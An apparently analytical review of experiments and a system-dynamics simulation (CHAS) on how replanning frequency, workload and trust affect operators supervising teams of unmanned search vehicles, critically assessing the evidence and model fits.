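| Measure | The nine operators at 30 seconds, compared with 120 seconds | The nine operators, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Less (p = 0.002) | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Fewer (p = 0.046) | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
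| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The evidence for the loss of area is stronger than the evidence for the result on targets found, which could easily have arisen by chance in a study with this many comparisons. When the analysis included the obedient operator's missions, the prompt interval had no significant overall effect on either measure. At prompt intervals between 45 and 120 seconds, the nine operators did about equally well on both measures. Human guidance made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets.

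Overload is a poor explanation for why these nine operators did worse at the 30-second interval. They were busy only 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% warning level, and their utilization did not differ significantly between the three intervals. The obedient operator, who had almost nothing to decide, also covered less area when prompts came more often.

Cummings and colleagues offer a likely reason, based on how the vehicles receive tasks. New tracking and attack tasks reach the vehicles only when the operator approves a plan. If the next replan is two minutes away, the vehicles can search until then, but if it is 30 seconds away, they turn to the new tasks sooner and search less. Even an operator who never tired would lose some search area. Reducing the operator's workload would not recover that area, though giving search a higher priority might.

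With replanning every 30 seconds instead of every 120, the nine operators covered less ground, but the unguided automation's coverage fell even more, so the operators outperformed it by a wider margin. Leaving the vehicles alone would therefore have made the search worse.

The 50% improvement in targets found applies to nine operators whom the experimenters selected afterwards because they had followed the prompts. These nine had also performed better than the other 22, so a typical operator presumably adds less.

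### More replanning under a heavier load

Clare examined a more demanding experiment, which he and Cummings had published in 2011. Here, too, 31 people took part in 10-minute missions, and he compared missions that had prompts every 30 seconds with missions that had them every 45. Operators had twice as many targets to identify and 71% more chat messages than in the 60 missions he had analysed earlier. Work other than replanning and creating search tasks took up about 45% of their time.

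On average, operators with the faster prompts spent almost the whole mission above 70% utilization, while those with the slower prompts exceeded it only briefly at the start. The faster group intervened more often but covered no more area. Clare takes this as evidence that interventions lose value once workload gets too high.

The comparison shows that more intervention stopped helping, but not that it did harm, since the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. Operators, whether overloaded or relaxed, may also have been unable to change the final figure much because the vehicles searched so quickly on their own. Clare estimated that the vehicles in this experiment could search 30 cells of the map per second without human guidance, ten times as many as in the 60 missions. Even though the search slows as unsearched ground runs out, vehicles at that speed would cover nearly all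 of the map's 4,150 cells in 10 minutes.

It is also unclear whether this is a second experiment. The number of people, the length of the missions and the two prompt intervals match the 2010 study. The workload figures match less well. In the 2010 study, the nine operators who followed the prompts were busy 44% of the time in total, while in this one the other work alone took up about that share of operators' time. The two sets of missions should count as one piece of evidence unless they turn out to be separate.

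### Letting operators choose the rate

If rapid prompts overload operators, letting them slow the prompts down should help. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Twenty-nine people each took part in three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All had used the simulation before, though 13 had only half an hour of practice immediately beforehand.

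Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. They left it alone in 12 of the 29 missions where prompts started at 30-second intervals and in eight of those where they started at 120. Operators who did change it tended to speed up slow prompts and slow down fast ones, but the starting interval still strongly affected the average over the mission, which was 65 seconds for missions that started at 30, 70 seconds for those that started at 45 and 102 seconds for those that started at 120.

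The starting interval also affected performance. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked targets for the smallest share of the time. Those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. All three differences were significant (p < 0.001), but area covered did not differ significantly. Among the nine operators, by contrast, area covered fell most clearly, and neither tracking nor attacks seemed to suffer.

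Clare and colleagues conclude that starting with rapid prompts can lower performance, but their other measurements don't make clear how. The starting interval had no significant effect on how often operators actually replanned, how busy they were or how busy they felt. Operators seem to have been able to regulate their workload with the dial, so neither more replanning nor higher utilization explains the difference in performance.

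The prompts themselves could have caused some of the poorer performance. A sound and a flashing button can break an operator's concentration on a target even if the operator ignores them, and utilization would not measure the lost attention. The missions also had different layouts. The experimenters designed the missions to be equally difficult, but the paper does not report whether each layout appeared equally often with each starting interval. If one layout was always paired with the 30-second start, badly placed targets could account for the result.

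### The best searches had more replanning

The 60 missions from which Clare built his model seem to show the opposite, that operators who replan more do better. In these missions, nobody set how often operators replanned, and operators could follow or ignore the scheduler's prompts.

Clare used a statistical method to group missions with similar results, then compared the 11 missions that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least. In the best missions, operators replanned more often (p = 0.003), created more search tasks (p < 0.001) and spent less time judging each plan (p = 0.022). The operators' utilization was not significantly higher.

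An operator who spends four minutes of a mission on the replan screen can judge 12 plans at 20 seconds each, or 24 at 10 seconds each. More interventions therefore do not necessarily mean a higher workload, and the number of interventions alone is weak evidence of whether an operator is close to overload.

Clare ran one mission with an obedient operator, and it covered 56.2% of the area. The 60 missions averaged 61.7%, and the best group averaged 76.6%. Human value added was about 5 percentage points for the average mission and 20 for the best ones. The 20-point figure probably overstates what good operators can reliably add, because Clare picked the best missions by their results and so included some that were lucky. The baseline also comes from a single mission.

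When he instead ranked the same missions by targets found, operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions. More replanning was associated with a wider search, which is useful, but the goal of the search was to find targets.

The operators' opinions of the scheduler do not fit well with a simple version of the overload loop. Operators in the best missions were less satisfied with its plans than those in the worst (p = 0.007), and across all the missions, less satisfied operators created more search tasks. Clare uses satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, which nobody had measured directly. If that is fair, distrust led operators to intervene more, as the loop requires, but it was associated with better searches. The scheduler was short-sighted, so operators who realised this had good reason to intervene.

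Clare's experiment was originally about the formula that the scheduler uses to score plans, so the same missions also allow a comparison between operators who were given different control over it. Ten people could not change the formula, ten could select any combination of five goals, and ten could select only one goal at a time. The last group had to keep switching, and changed the formula 28 times per mission on average, against 12 times for those who could combine goals. This extra intervention did not significantly change utilization or the area covered. The operators with one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of one type of mission (7.0 out of 10, against 5.9).

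Three of them also destroyed a hostile target before the rules allowed it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare could not tell whether the cause was the extra switching, too little training or a badly designed screen. The two versions also differed in what an operator could ask for, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of replanning frequency. Still, the wider searches seen among frequent replanners did not appear when the screen's design required more interventions.

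### Why it matters who sets the rate

Operators in the 60 missions chose how often to replan, and the factors behind that choice, most obviously skill, also affect the result. A skilled operator reads the replan screen quickly, which leaves time to replan more often, and may also be better at spotting neglected parts of the map. Such an operator would cover more area and replan more often even if the additional replans achieved nothing. The short decision times in the best missions fit this explanation, but they would also fit the view that frequent, quick replanning is itself a better way to work.

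A mission that is going badly distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Imagine that a team covers 65% of the map in an ordinary mission with 10 replans. In another mission, the vehicles are busy tracking early on, and 10 replans would bring coverage to only 50%. The worried operator replans 20 times and reaches 55%, so the extra replans gain 5 points. But someone comparing the two records would see that the operator who replanned twice as often covered 10 points less, and might conclude that replanning does harm.

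Intervention looks more helpful than it is when skilled operators intervene more often, and less helpful when operators intervene because a mission is going badly. Both biases probably affect most records of real operations, and they may not cancel out. In the 60 missions, the association between intervention and performance was positive, so trouble during the missions cannot have produced it, although it may have hidden part of a real benefit. The same doubt applies to the 2010 claim about operators who imposed their own rapid replans. They chose to do so, perhaps because their missions were already going wrong.

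When the experimenter assigns an operator prompts every 30 seconds in the second mission, that rate cannot depend on how well the mission is going. In the experiments with fixed prompts, each person also experienced all the intervals, so a skilled operator raised the results at every interval. The nine operators' smaller area at 30 seconds is therefore better evidence about cause than the 60 missions are, even with so few people. Their comparison with the obedient operator lacks this advantage because it compares nine selected people with somebody else.

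Assigned prompts also have a weakness, since operators can ignore them. If most do, the 30- and 120-second missions may contain similar amounts of replanning, and comparing them will understate the effect of replanning. Analysing only the operators who followed the schedule gives a larger contrast in replanning, but the result then applies to cooperative operators, who may be the least likely to get into trouble. In the experiment with the dial, the starting interval changed the results without changing the average rate of replanning, so the prompt schedule can be a poor guide to how often operators replan.

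A stricter experiment would control the button as well as the prompt, so that the replan screen opened only at assigned times. It would also need to keep the vehicles' task lists up to date between replans. Otherwise the experimenter would again be varying the vehicles' search time along with the operator's workload.

Even that would test only how intervention affects performance. To test the other half of the loop, whether poor performance leads operators to intervene more, an experimenter would have to make some searches go badly on purpose, for instance by slowing the vehicles at random moments, and count how often the operators then stepped in. None of these experiments did this. The closest evidence they offer is the link between dissatisfaction and search tasks, but the operators gave those ratings after the mission, when they already knew how it had gone.

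## How a simulation turns poor performance into overload

Clare combined both halves of the loop in his Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) simulation. It calculates how one operator's trust, workload and interventions change over a 20-minute mission, and how they affect the area the vehicles search.

CHAS is a system dynamics model, a type of model that tracks quantities that build up or drain away, such as searched ground or trust, and uses equations to calculate how fast each is changing. The computer repeats the calculation every eighth of a second. The simulated operator creates search tasks in a steady, continuous flow, for example 2.9 every two minutes, and the simulation does not represent individual vehicles, targets or mouse clicks.

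Wang and Kosowski rebuilt the model and got similar results from the same inputs, so the arithmetic seems sound, but this doesn't show whether real operators behave like the equations. Clare fitted different settings to the best, the worst and the average of the 60 missions. The model is easiest to understand with the average settings.

### Covering the map

The map has 4,150 cells, and a cell counts as searched once a vehicle has passed through it. The search proceeds at this rate:

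new cells per second = share of the map still unsearched × (automation's search speed + human value added)

Because vehicles revisit old ground, the unsearched share acts as the chance that the next cell is a new one.

Clare calculated the automation's search speed, 2.9 cells per second, by setting human value added to zero and fitting the formula to the obedient operator's mission. At that speed, the vehicles would cover about 57% of the map in 20 minutes, and in the real mission they covered 56.2%. The agreement shows that the formula has roughly the right shape, but the speed comes from only one mission.

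Human value added is also measured as a speed here, so an operator who adds 0.7 cells per second raises the total from 2.9 to 3.6. The increase comes from the operator's search tasks, which send the vehicles to places they haven't been, and not from the vehicles moving faster.

### Noticing a slow search

The simulated operator sees changes in the search rate late, after about 150 seconds on average, and hardly notices brief ones. The operator also has an expectation of how fast the search should go, which drifts towards what they perceive:

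change in expected performance per second = (perceived performance − expected performance) ÷ 190 seconds

The gap between the two sets off the operator's reaction:

gap = (expected performance − perceived performance) ÷ expected performance

An operator who expects 4 new cells per second and perceives 3 has a gap of 25%. Because disappointment depends on expectations as well as results, an operator who expects little can be content with a poor search.

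Nobody measured operators' perceptions or expectations in the 60 missions, so Clare chose values that made the simulated missions resemble the real ones. In the simulation, the average operator starts by expecting 9.8 cells per second, more than three times what the vehicles manage alone and twice the speed that Clare estimated for the best missions. It is hard to believe that real operators expected that much, and the number probably makes up for something else that the equations leave out.

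The gap has another source besides poor searching. New ground runs out, so the rate of finding it falls even when the vehicles and the operator do exactly as well as before. Expectations follow about three minutes behind, which keeps a gap open. If the search speed is constant, the equations bring the gap to

lasting gap = 190 seconds × search speed ÷ 4,150 cells

This is 13% at the automation's 2.9 cells per second, and 16% at 3.6. Performance always falls slightly short of the simulated operator's expectations, because those expectations never adjust for the last corners of a map taking longer. A real operator, who can see the map, might well allow for that.

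### From disappointment to distrust

CHAS next converts the gap into perceived automation capability, the operator's current impression of how good the scheduler is:

perceived capability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(12 × (gap − 0.13)))

With no gap, perceived capability is 83%. It falls to 50% at a gap of 13% and to about 12% at a gap of 30%. Clare chose a curve that is steep in the middle because earlier research suggested that trust drops quickly once automation becomes unreliable enough.

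Trust then moves towards perceived capability, but slowly:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ 410 seconds

If trust stands at 60% and perceived capability drops to 19%, the 41-point gap makes trust fall at first by 0.1 points per second, or about 6 points in the first minute. The fall slows as trust gets closer to 19%, and after 410 seconds trust has covered 63% of the distance. In a 20-minute mission, an operator who starts with the wrong level of trust may spend a third of the time correcting it.

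Whether trust rises or falls depends on its current level. An operator whose trust is 30% and who sees the scheduler's capability as 50% becomes more trusting, even though the search is still below expectations. Poor performance therefore leads to more intervention only if it pushes perceived capability below the operator's current trust.

### From distrust to search tasks

The less the operator trusts the scheduler, the more search tasks they create. The rate can range from 1.9 to 8 tasks every two minutes, and is about 2.6 at 50% trust, 5 at 25% and 6.6 at 10%. Each search task also leads to 1.1 replans on average, because the vehicles do not take on a new task until the operator approves a plan that contains it.

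This curve depends on satisfaction ratings, which are used as a proxy for trust. Clare divided each rating, given on a scale of 1 to 5, by 5, so a trust level of 40% means that someone rated the plans 2 out of 5 after the mission. Ratings given after the mission are weak evidence for a quantity that changes second by second in the model.

Wang and Kosowski defend the use of such hard-to-measure quantities with an argument from Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), the book that founded this kind of modelling. Leaving trust out is equivalent to assuming that its effect is zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. This is a good reason to include trust in some form, but it doesn't support any particular curve.

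### What the search tasks are worth

Clare estimated how much search tasks help by fitting a search speed to each of three groups of missions and subtracting the automation's speed of 2.9 cells per second.

| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Fitted search speed (cells per second) | Human value added (cells per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that covered the least area | 2.38 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
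| All 60 | 2.90 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Those that covered the most area | 4.42 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

He then drew an S-shaped curve close to these three points. It levels off at −1 for operators who create very few search tasks and at 2 for those who create many. It switches from subtracting to adding at about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes.

The curve probably overstates the benefit of creating more search tasks, because it includes the effects of skill and luck in the best missions. Taken literally, the step from 2.90 to 4.42 means that each extra task adds about 100 newly searched cells early in a mission, when nearly all the ground is unsearched. The three search vehicles together need about 35 seconds to cover that many.

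The lower end of the curve contradicts the definition of human value added. Clare set zero as the value for the mission in which the obedient operator created no search tasks, but on the curve, an operator who creates none slows the search by a full cell per second. The contradiction never shows up in a simulation, because the simulated operator always creates at least 1.9 search tasks every two minutes. But it suggests that the operators in the worst missions did badly for some reason other than creating too few search tasks.

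### What overload takes away

Search tasks and replans take time on top of the operator's other duties, which are the prompted work. CHAS adds them all up over each two-minute period:

utilization = (search tasks × 2.8 seconds + replans × 6.5 seconds) ÷ 120 seconds + share of time taken by other duties

The model caps utilization at 100%. In an ordinary mission, other duties take up 30% of the operator's time at the start and fall steadily to 6%. An operator who creates 2.9 search tasks every two minutes spends another 24% on these and the replans that go with them, so utilization starts at about 54%.

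High utilization reduces the benefit of the search tasks:

human value added = value of the search tasks × share that survives overload

| Utilization | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that survives | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Clare used two curves in CHAS instead of a single inverted-U curve of performance against workload. One represents the benefit of more search tasks, and the other represents the harm from being too busy. Multiplying them produces a peak whose position shifts with the amount of other work. System dynamics modellers avoid inverted-U curves because the link is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so it has no fixed sign, and because such a curve usually hides two separate causes.

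### The three loops

Counting negative links shows which of the model's three loops are balancing and which are reinforcing. What Clare calls the trust in automation loop runs as follows, with the sign of each link in brackets:

slower search → lower perceived performance (+) → larger gap (−) → lower perceived capability (−) → lower trust (+) → more search tasks (−) → more human value added (+) → faster search (+)

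The loop is balancing because it has an odd number of negative links (three). The operator notices that the search is slow, steps in and speeds it up.

The cognitive overload loop is the same as far as the extra search tasks:

slower search → lower perceived performance (+) → larger gap (−) → lower perceived capability (−) → lower trust (+) → more search tasks (−) → higher utilization (+) → smaller share of value that survives (−) → less human value added (+) → slower search (+)

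Four links in this loop are negative, and because that is an even number, the loop is reinforcing. A search that was already slow gets slower, and the operator responds with still more search tasks. Clare calls this a vicious cycle. A shorter version of the loop, from performance through trust and intervention to overload, has two negative links. Including the gap adds two more, so the loop is reinforcing in both versions.

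The expectations adjustment loop gives the operator another way to respond to a slow search, which is to get used to it:

slower search → lower perceived performance (+) → lower expectations (+) → smaller gap (+) → higher perceived capability (−) → higher trust (+) → fewer search tasks (−) → less human value added (+) → slower search (+)

This loop has two negative links, so it is also reinforcing. The operator lowers their standards and stops helping, and the search gets worse. This holds only while the operator has time to spare and search tasks help. When the operator is deep in overload, fewer search tasks mean lower utilization and more human value added. This adds a third negative link and makes the loop balancing, so lowering standards may help the operator recover from overload.

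*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) describes a simpler model related to CHAS, in which an operator takes manual control of search-and-rescue robots. Expectations are fixed in this model, so it has only the trust and overload loops. The diagram labels both loops as balancing, but Clare's thesis from the same year calls the overload loop reinforcing.

The thesis is right by the counting rule, because the overload loop that Gao and colleagues describe has only two negative links. Lower trust leads to more manual control, and above 70% workload, further increases reduce the value the operator adds. The label may reflect the loop's effect on its neighbour, since Gao and colleagues write that overload counteracted the benefit of extra manual control. But a loop is balancing only if it counteracts changes within itself, and the overload loop amplifies them.

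### When the higher rate loses

A simplified example shows how the same number of search tasks can help one operator and overload another. It uses the two rates from Clare's data: 2.90 search tasks every two minutes, which corresponds to 0.7 cells per second, and 4.42, which corresponds to 2.0. For illustration, it assumes that each search task takes 5 seconds and requires one 8-second replan, and that the surviving share falls linearly from 1 at 70% utilization to 0 at 100%.

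At 13 seconds per task, the lower rate takes up 31% of the operator's time and the higher rate 48%, and other duties add to this.

| Other duties | Search tasks per two minutes | Utilization | Share that survives | Human value added (cells per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.90 | 51% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 4.42 | 68% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 45% | 2.90 | 76% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 45% | 4.42 | 93% | 0.24 | 0.47 |

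When other duties take 20% of the time, the operator who creates more search tasks adds nearly three times as much as the other operator. When they take 45%, roughly the level in Clare's high-load experiment, that operator adds slightly less than the other. If these speeds lasted for a whole 20-minute mission, the team whose operator creates more search tasks would cover 76% of the map at the 20% level, and the other team would cover 65%. At the 45% level, both teams would cover between 62% and 63%.

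Even the overloaded operator's team does better than the vehicles alone, which would cover 57%.

The two rates nearly tie at 45% because they lie on opposite sides of a peak in Clare's curve. In the example, the operator with heavy duties does best between them, at about 3.5 search tasks every two minutes, which adds about 0.84 cells per second. An experimenter who tested only the rates of 2.90 and 4.42 would find almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that more intervention just stops helping.

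The operator's utilization is 83% at that peak, so crossing 70% does not by itself start the vicious circle. Between 70% and 83%, each extra search task is worth less but still brings a net gain, so the balancing loop is stronger than the vicious circle. In one of Clare's own simulations, the vicious circle became the stronger loop at around 80%.

The result also depends on how long each task takes. With Clare's fitted times and his table for overload, an operator whose other duties take 45% of the time still does better at the higher rate, with 1.20 cells per second compared with 0.70 at the lower rate. The two rates break even only when other duties take about 50% of the time. In the best missions, operators were even faster, needing 4.5 seconds per replan and fewer replans per search task. At that speed, 4.42 search tasks and heavy duties together bring utilization to only 70%, and almost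 nothing is lost. A quicker replan screen could therefore help an operator as much as a lighter message load.

### Once round the vicious circle

Suppose the operator with light duties is creating 4.42 search tasks every two minutes, and the search speed is 4.9 cells per second. Then a burst of new targets and messages raises other duties from 20% to 45%. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores the shrinking of the unsearched area and assumes that the operator sees the change at once and keeps expecting 4.9 cells per second.

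The operator does nothing differently, but their utilization rises to 93% and the value they add falls from 2.0 to 0.47 cells per second. The search slows to 3.37, a gap of 31%. Perceived capability drops to 10%. An operator who creates 4.42 search tasks has a trust level of 29%, which falls to about 25% over the next two minutes.

At that level of trust, the operator responds to the slow search by creating about 5 search tasks every two minutes. These tasks take 65 seconds out of every 120, so utilization reaches 99%. This removes nearly all of the operator's remaining contribution, which shrinks to about 0.05 cells per second. The search slows to 2.95, and the gap widens to 40%.

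In the full model, the gap would open more gradually and expectations would begin to fall, both of which would weaken the reaction. But the gap would also widen as less ground remained unsearched, which would strengthen the reaction.

After one round of the vicious circle, more search tasks can do little further harm, because the vehicles continue to search at 2.9 cells per second whatever the operator does. Once the operator gets used to the slower search, the gap between expected and actual performance shrinks to the 13% that comes from having less ground left to search, and perceived capability returns to about 50%. That is well above the operator's trust, so trust recovers, the operator creates fewer search tasks, and utilization falls. With these settings, the vicious circle is temporary, even if the operator's other duties remain heavy.

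If expectations took 300 seconds to adjust instead of 190, the overload would not end. The lasting gap would be above 20%, so trust would stay at about 25% and the operator would go on creating nearly 5 search tasks every two minutes at 98% utilization. Whether the overload lasts in this example therefore depends on how fast operators revise their expectations, a rate Clare estimated by fitting curves.

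### Assumptions that decide the outcome

Overload in CHAS can reduce human value added to zero but never below it, so simulations with CHAS cannot show that an overloaded operator is worse than no operator unless someone changes the curve that sets this limit. Clare reasoned that a fully occupied operator's attention narrows, so they miss prompts or even freeze. He left open whether they would also make mistakes that slow the vehicles down, and he noted that the zero limit does not hold for automation that frequent commands disturb directly.

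The simulated operator can still slow the search by creating too few search tasks. Under overload, the multiplication shrinks this negative effect just as it shrinks positive ones. An operator who subtracts 0.5 cells per second when relaxed subtracts only 0.05 at 90% utilization, so extra messages from command would, oddly, improve the search.

Clare took the 70% threshold from the earlier studies of operators' limits. The curve, which stays flat and then drops steeply, resembles the one Rudolph and Repenning used for stress. Neither the threshold nor the curve's shape could have come from the 60 missions, because average utilization in them stayed below 70%. If the true threshold for a particular system is 85%, the operator in the example never becomes overloaded at the lower rate and has much more spare capacity at the higher one.

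Replanning enters the model only through the formula for utilization, so it takes up the operator's time and has no benefit of its own. Clare acknowledges that when he set replanning almost to zero, the simulated search did not suffer, although in reality the vehicles would never have received the new search tasks. If more replanning lowers performance in the simulation, that result therefore follows from the model's assumptions and cannot support the experiments that seemed to find the same thing.

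CHAS also has no queue, so a message that arrives while the operator is at 100% utilization doesn't wait for an answer. Tasks take as long for an exhausted operator as for a fresh one. Unfinished work does not pile up as it does in Rudolph and Repenning's model, so the operator's capacity returns as soon as the prompts become less frequent. These assumptions may suit a short search mission, but they would understate the danger wherever stopped vehicles have to wait for help.

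The most important omission in CHAS may be how overload affects an operator's wish to intervene. In the model, a busy operator creates as many search tasks as an idle one with the same trust. But operators' comments in a later experiment of Clare's suggested that people under a heavy workload tend to rely on the automation for relief. That would add a short balancing loop, in which more search tasks raise utilization and higher utilization leads the operator to create fewer. If this reaction is strong, overloaded operators intervene less before distrust can drive them to intervene more, and the vicious circle never starts.

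## What the simulation predicts and how it was tested

CHAS mainly predicts that an operator can trust the scheduler too much or too little. Clare ran the simulation with the average settings from the 60 missions and varied only the operator's initial trust, from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. The team covered the most area when initial trust was between 25% and 50%, which led the operator to create 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes on average. Operators who started with more trust left the short-sighted scheduler alone too often. Those who started below 25% created so many search tasks that their utilization passed 70% and the tasks lost value.

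Clare concedes that a trust level of 25% to 50% has no practical meaning. On his scale, it corresponds to rating the scheduler's plans between 1.25 and 2.5 out of 5, and the average rating was 2.82. The rate of intervention is easier to use. Operators in the 60 missions created an average of 2.90 search tasks every two minutes, which is below the best range, while those in the best missions created 4.42. The simulation therefore implies that a typical operator should intervene more in this mission.

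Clare notes that the best range agrees with earlier experiments in which prompts every 30 to 45 seconds gave the best performance. The agreement is loose, since those prompts came 2.7 to 4 times every two minutes and were for replanning, whereas the simulation's figure counts search tasks. In both experiments he cites, operators also found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds.

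The peak follows from two curves that Clare assumed, one for the benefit of search tasks and one for the harm from overload, so its existence is not much of a discovery. He lists his dependence on such assumed curves as a major limitation. The simulation adds an estimate of where the peak lies. Beyond the peak, performance falls only until overload has cancelled the operator's contribution. The exception is a variant for robot swarms, which frequent commands disturb directly. In that variant, Clare let too many commands leave the team worse off than the vehicles alone.

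### How much the exact rate matters

People differ in how much work they can handle, so Clare varied the level of utilization at which overload begins. The best rate was 4.5 interventions every two minutes with a threshold of 50% and 6 with a threshold of 90%. Coverage improved little between the two rates, and Clare concludes that the system may tolerate operators of quite different ability.

The curve is flat there because the benefit of search tasks has levelled off at about the rate of the best missions, so the operator can gain almost nothing more. A designer who asks for 4.5 interventions when 6 would be ideal therefore lowers performance very little. The flatness also means that an experimenter would need a great many missions to find the peak.

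Clare ran the simulation repeatedly with randomly drawn settings and found that operators would need an initial trust of 80% to 100% for half of them to stay below 70% utilization for a whole mission. That is far above the range that gives the best search, so a designer who treats 70% as a strict limit would have to give up some coverage.

The vicious circle appears most clearly in two runs that differed only in the amount of prompted work. Utilization stayed near 50% in one and above 75% in the other. About 150 seconds into the busier run, overload began to outweigh the benefit of extra search tasks. The simulated operator kept creating more of these tasks but contributed less and less to the search. Final coverage was lower than in the quieter run, though Clare says it did not fall dramatically.

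### How closely the simulation matches past missions

Clare fitted CHAS to the 60 missions and to the high-load experiment. An optimization program adjusted the unmeasured settings, such as initial trust and the operator's reaction delays, until the simulation resembled the data.

The table gives the R-squared for each fit, which is the squared correlation between simulation and data. It ranges from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

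| Missions | Area covered | Utilization | Search tasks | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Those of the 60 that covered the least area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Those of the 60 that covered the most area | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| High load, prompts every 30 seconds | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| High load, prompts every 45 seconds | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

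The fit is excellent for area covered, modest for utilization and close to zero for replanning. In the high-load experiment, the simulation could not reproduce changes in replanning because Clare entered the replanning rate as a constant. In the 60 missions, the simulation calculated replanning from the number of search tasks, but the predictions were poor. CHAS therefore explains almost nothing about when operators replan, the intervention that the MIT experiments varied.

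Utilization sets off the overload loop, so the simulation's weak fit to the utilization data is a problem. With 30-second prompts, the real operators got slightly busier during the first half of the mission and then less busy, while the simulated operator did the opposite. Clare attributes this to his assumption that prompted work changes linearly. He also ran the same missions through a later version of Nehme's queue simulation, which models neither trust nor a link from poor performance to more intervention. It predicted average utilization more accurately than CHAS for the 30-second prompts and about as well for the 45-second ones.

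The search-task fits in the high-load experiment are close, but each uses only five points, because a 10-minute mission contains five two-minute periods. The program could adjust initial trust, initial expectations and three delays, about as many settings as there were points to match. The same settings also had to fit utilization and area covered, which made a close fit somewhat harder to get.

### Why a good fit for area covered says little about the loop

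Area covered is a running total, so it can only rise, and it has to level off as unsearched ground runs out. Almost any reasonable model of a search will therefore produce a curve of about the right shape. For example, when Clare fitted the obedient operator's mission using only the vehicles' search speed, the R-squared was 0.993, higher than for any of the fits that included trust and overload.

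R-squared is also a weak test here, because it compares the shapes of two curves and ignores a constant difference in height or scale. By Clare's coverage formula, the vehicles alone finish with 57% of the map covered and the best teams with 76%, yet R-squared between the two curves, sampled every two minutes, is 0.995. By this measure, a model that left out everything the best operators contributed would still appear to fit the best teams' results.

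The high-load experiment is even less informative about overload. The vehicles were so fast that, by the formula, they would cover 98.7% of the map with no help and 99.0% with the greatest possible help, so the simulated teams had to finish with almost the same coverage whether or not overload had any effect. Clare nevertheless says that the simulation predicted coverage accurately here because of the interaction between the trust loop and the overload loop.

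Clare also raised and lowered 21 settings by 10%, one at a time, to test how much each one matters. No change moved final coverage by more than 7%. The most influential setting was part of the curve that converts search tasks into human value added, followed by the vehicles' own search speed. Five settings that determine workload had almost no effect, because utilization averaged 41% and never passed 70%. The overload loop was inactive throughout, so the good fit to the 60 missions is not evidence for it.

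A better test would compare the model with and without overload on missions where operators were overloaded and could still affect the result. Wang and Kosowski cite such a comparison for a queue model, which overestimated operators' performance until its developers included the effect of workload. That supports including overload in a model, but it is not evidence that overload makes operators intervene more.

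### An experiment that tried to change trust

Clare then used CHAS to predict the results of new missions, a harder test than fitting old ones. Forty-eight people, mostly students at MIT with an average age of 23, each flew two 20-minute missions with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. Clare, Cummings and Repenning also described the experiment in the journal *Human Factors* in 2015.

The experiment had three manipulations. The first was priming, which means giving people information beforehand to shift their attitudes. After training, a third of the participants read six favourable comments from earlier users about the scheduler, a third read six unfavourable ones, and the rest read none. The second was a line on a performance chart, which participants understood to be the average coverage of previous users. The line ended at 53.2% for half of them, the average of the worst earlier missions,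 and at 76.6% for the other half, the average of the best. The third was a 120-second delay in updating the chart, which each participant experienced in one of the two missions.

Every two minutes, a small window prompted participants to rate the system's performance, the performance they expected and their trust in the scheduler, each from 1 to 7, so Clare no longer had to infer trust from satisfaction ratings collected after the mission.

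| Manipulation | Coverage that CHAS predicted | Observed effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about the scheduler | 68.6% after unfavourable comments, 62.7% after none, 60.3% after favourable ones | No significant difference (p = 0.984) |
| Line on the chart | 67.5% with the high line, 62.7% with the low one | No significant difference (p = 0.961) |
| Delay in the chart | 66.1% without the delay, 63.1% with it | No significant difference (p = 0.486) |

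None of the three manipulations changed coverage in the group as a whole, but the priming did change trust. During the missions, people who had read favourable comments gave trust ratings 14.9% higher than people who had read none, and 24.2% higher than people who had read unfavourable ones. The unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with no comments. On a longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment, trust did not differ between the groups.

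The high line on the chart comes closer to testing the first half of the overload loop. It made the search look worse than it was, and people who saw it rated the system's performance lower. But their trust was no lower, and Clare found no measurable difference in how often they intervened. Some said they had tried to do more, while others felt that things were out of their control. They were 30% less confident in their own performance than people who saw the low line.

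This counts against the simple version of the loop, although CHAS can still be made to fit the data. Clare had intended the high line to raise expectations and so widen the gap that, in the model, drives trust, but it lowered them, and the gap hardly changed. When he reran the simulation with the small change in the gap that he had observed, the results agreed with the data. Because he made this adjustment after seeing the data, CHAS accommodated them rather than predicted them.

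The delayed chart was a weak manipulation. CHAS predicted a difference of only three percentage points, and operators could still judge progress from the dark overlay on the map. But the delay coincided with poorer attention elsewhere. Operators with the delayed chart correctly reclassified 52.6% of unknown targets after receiving new intelligence, compared with 71.4% without the delay.

Across all the missions, the ratings moved in the direction that CHAS assumes. Perceived performance declined, expectations stayed above it and fell more slowly, and trust went down. Clare accepts that this alone cannot establish that the gap between expected and perceived performance caused the loss of trust. Trust might equally have declined as people learned how the scheduler worked, and 42% of participants said they had trusted it less over time.

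### The result for gamers

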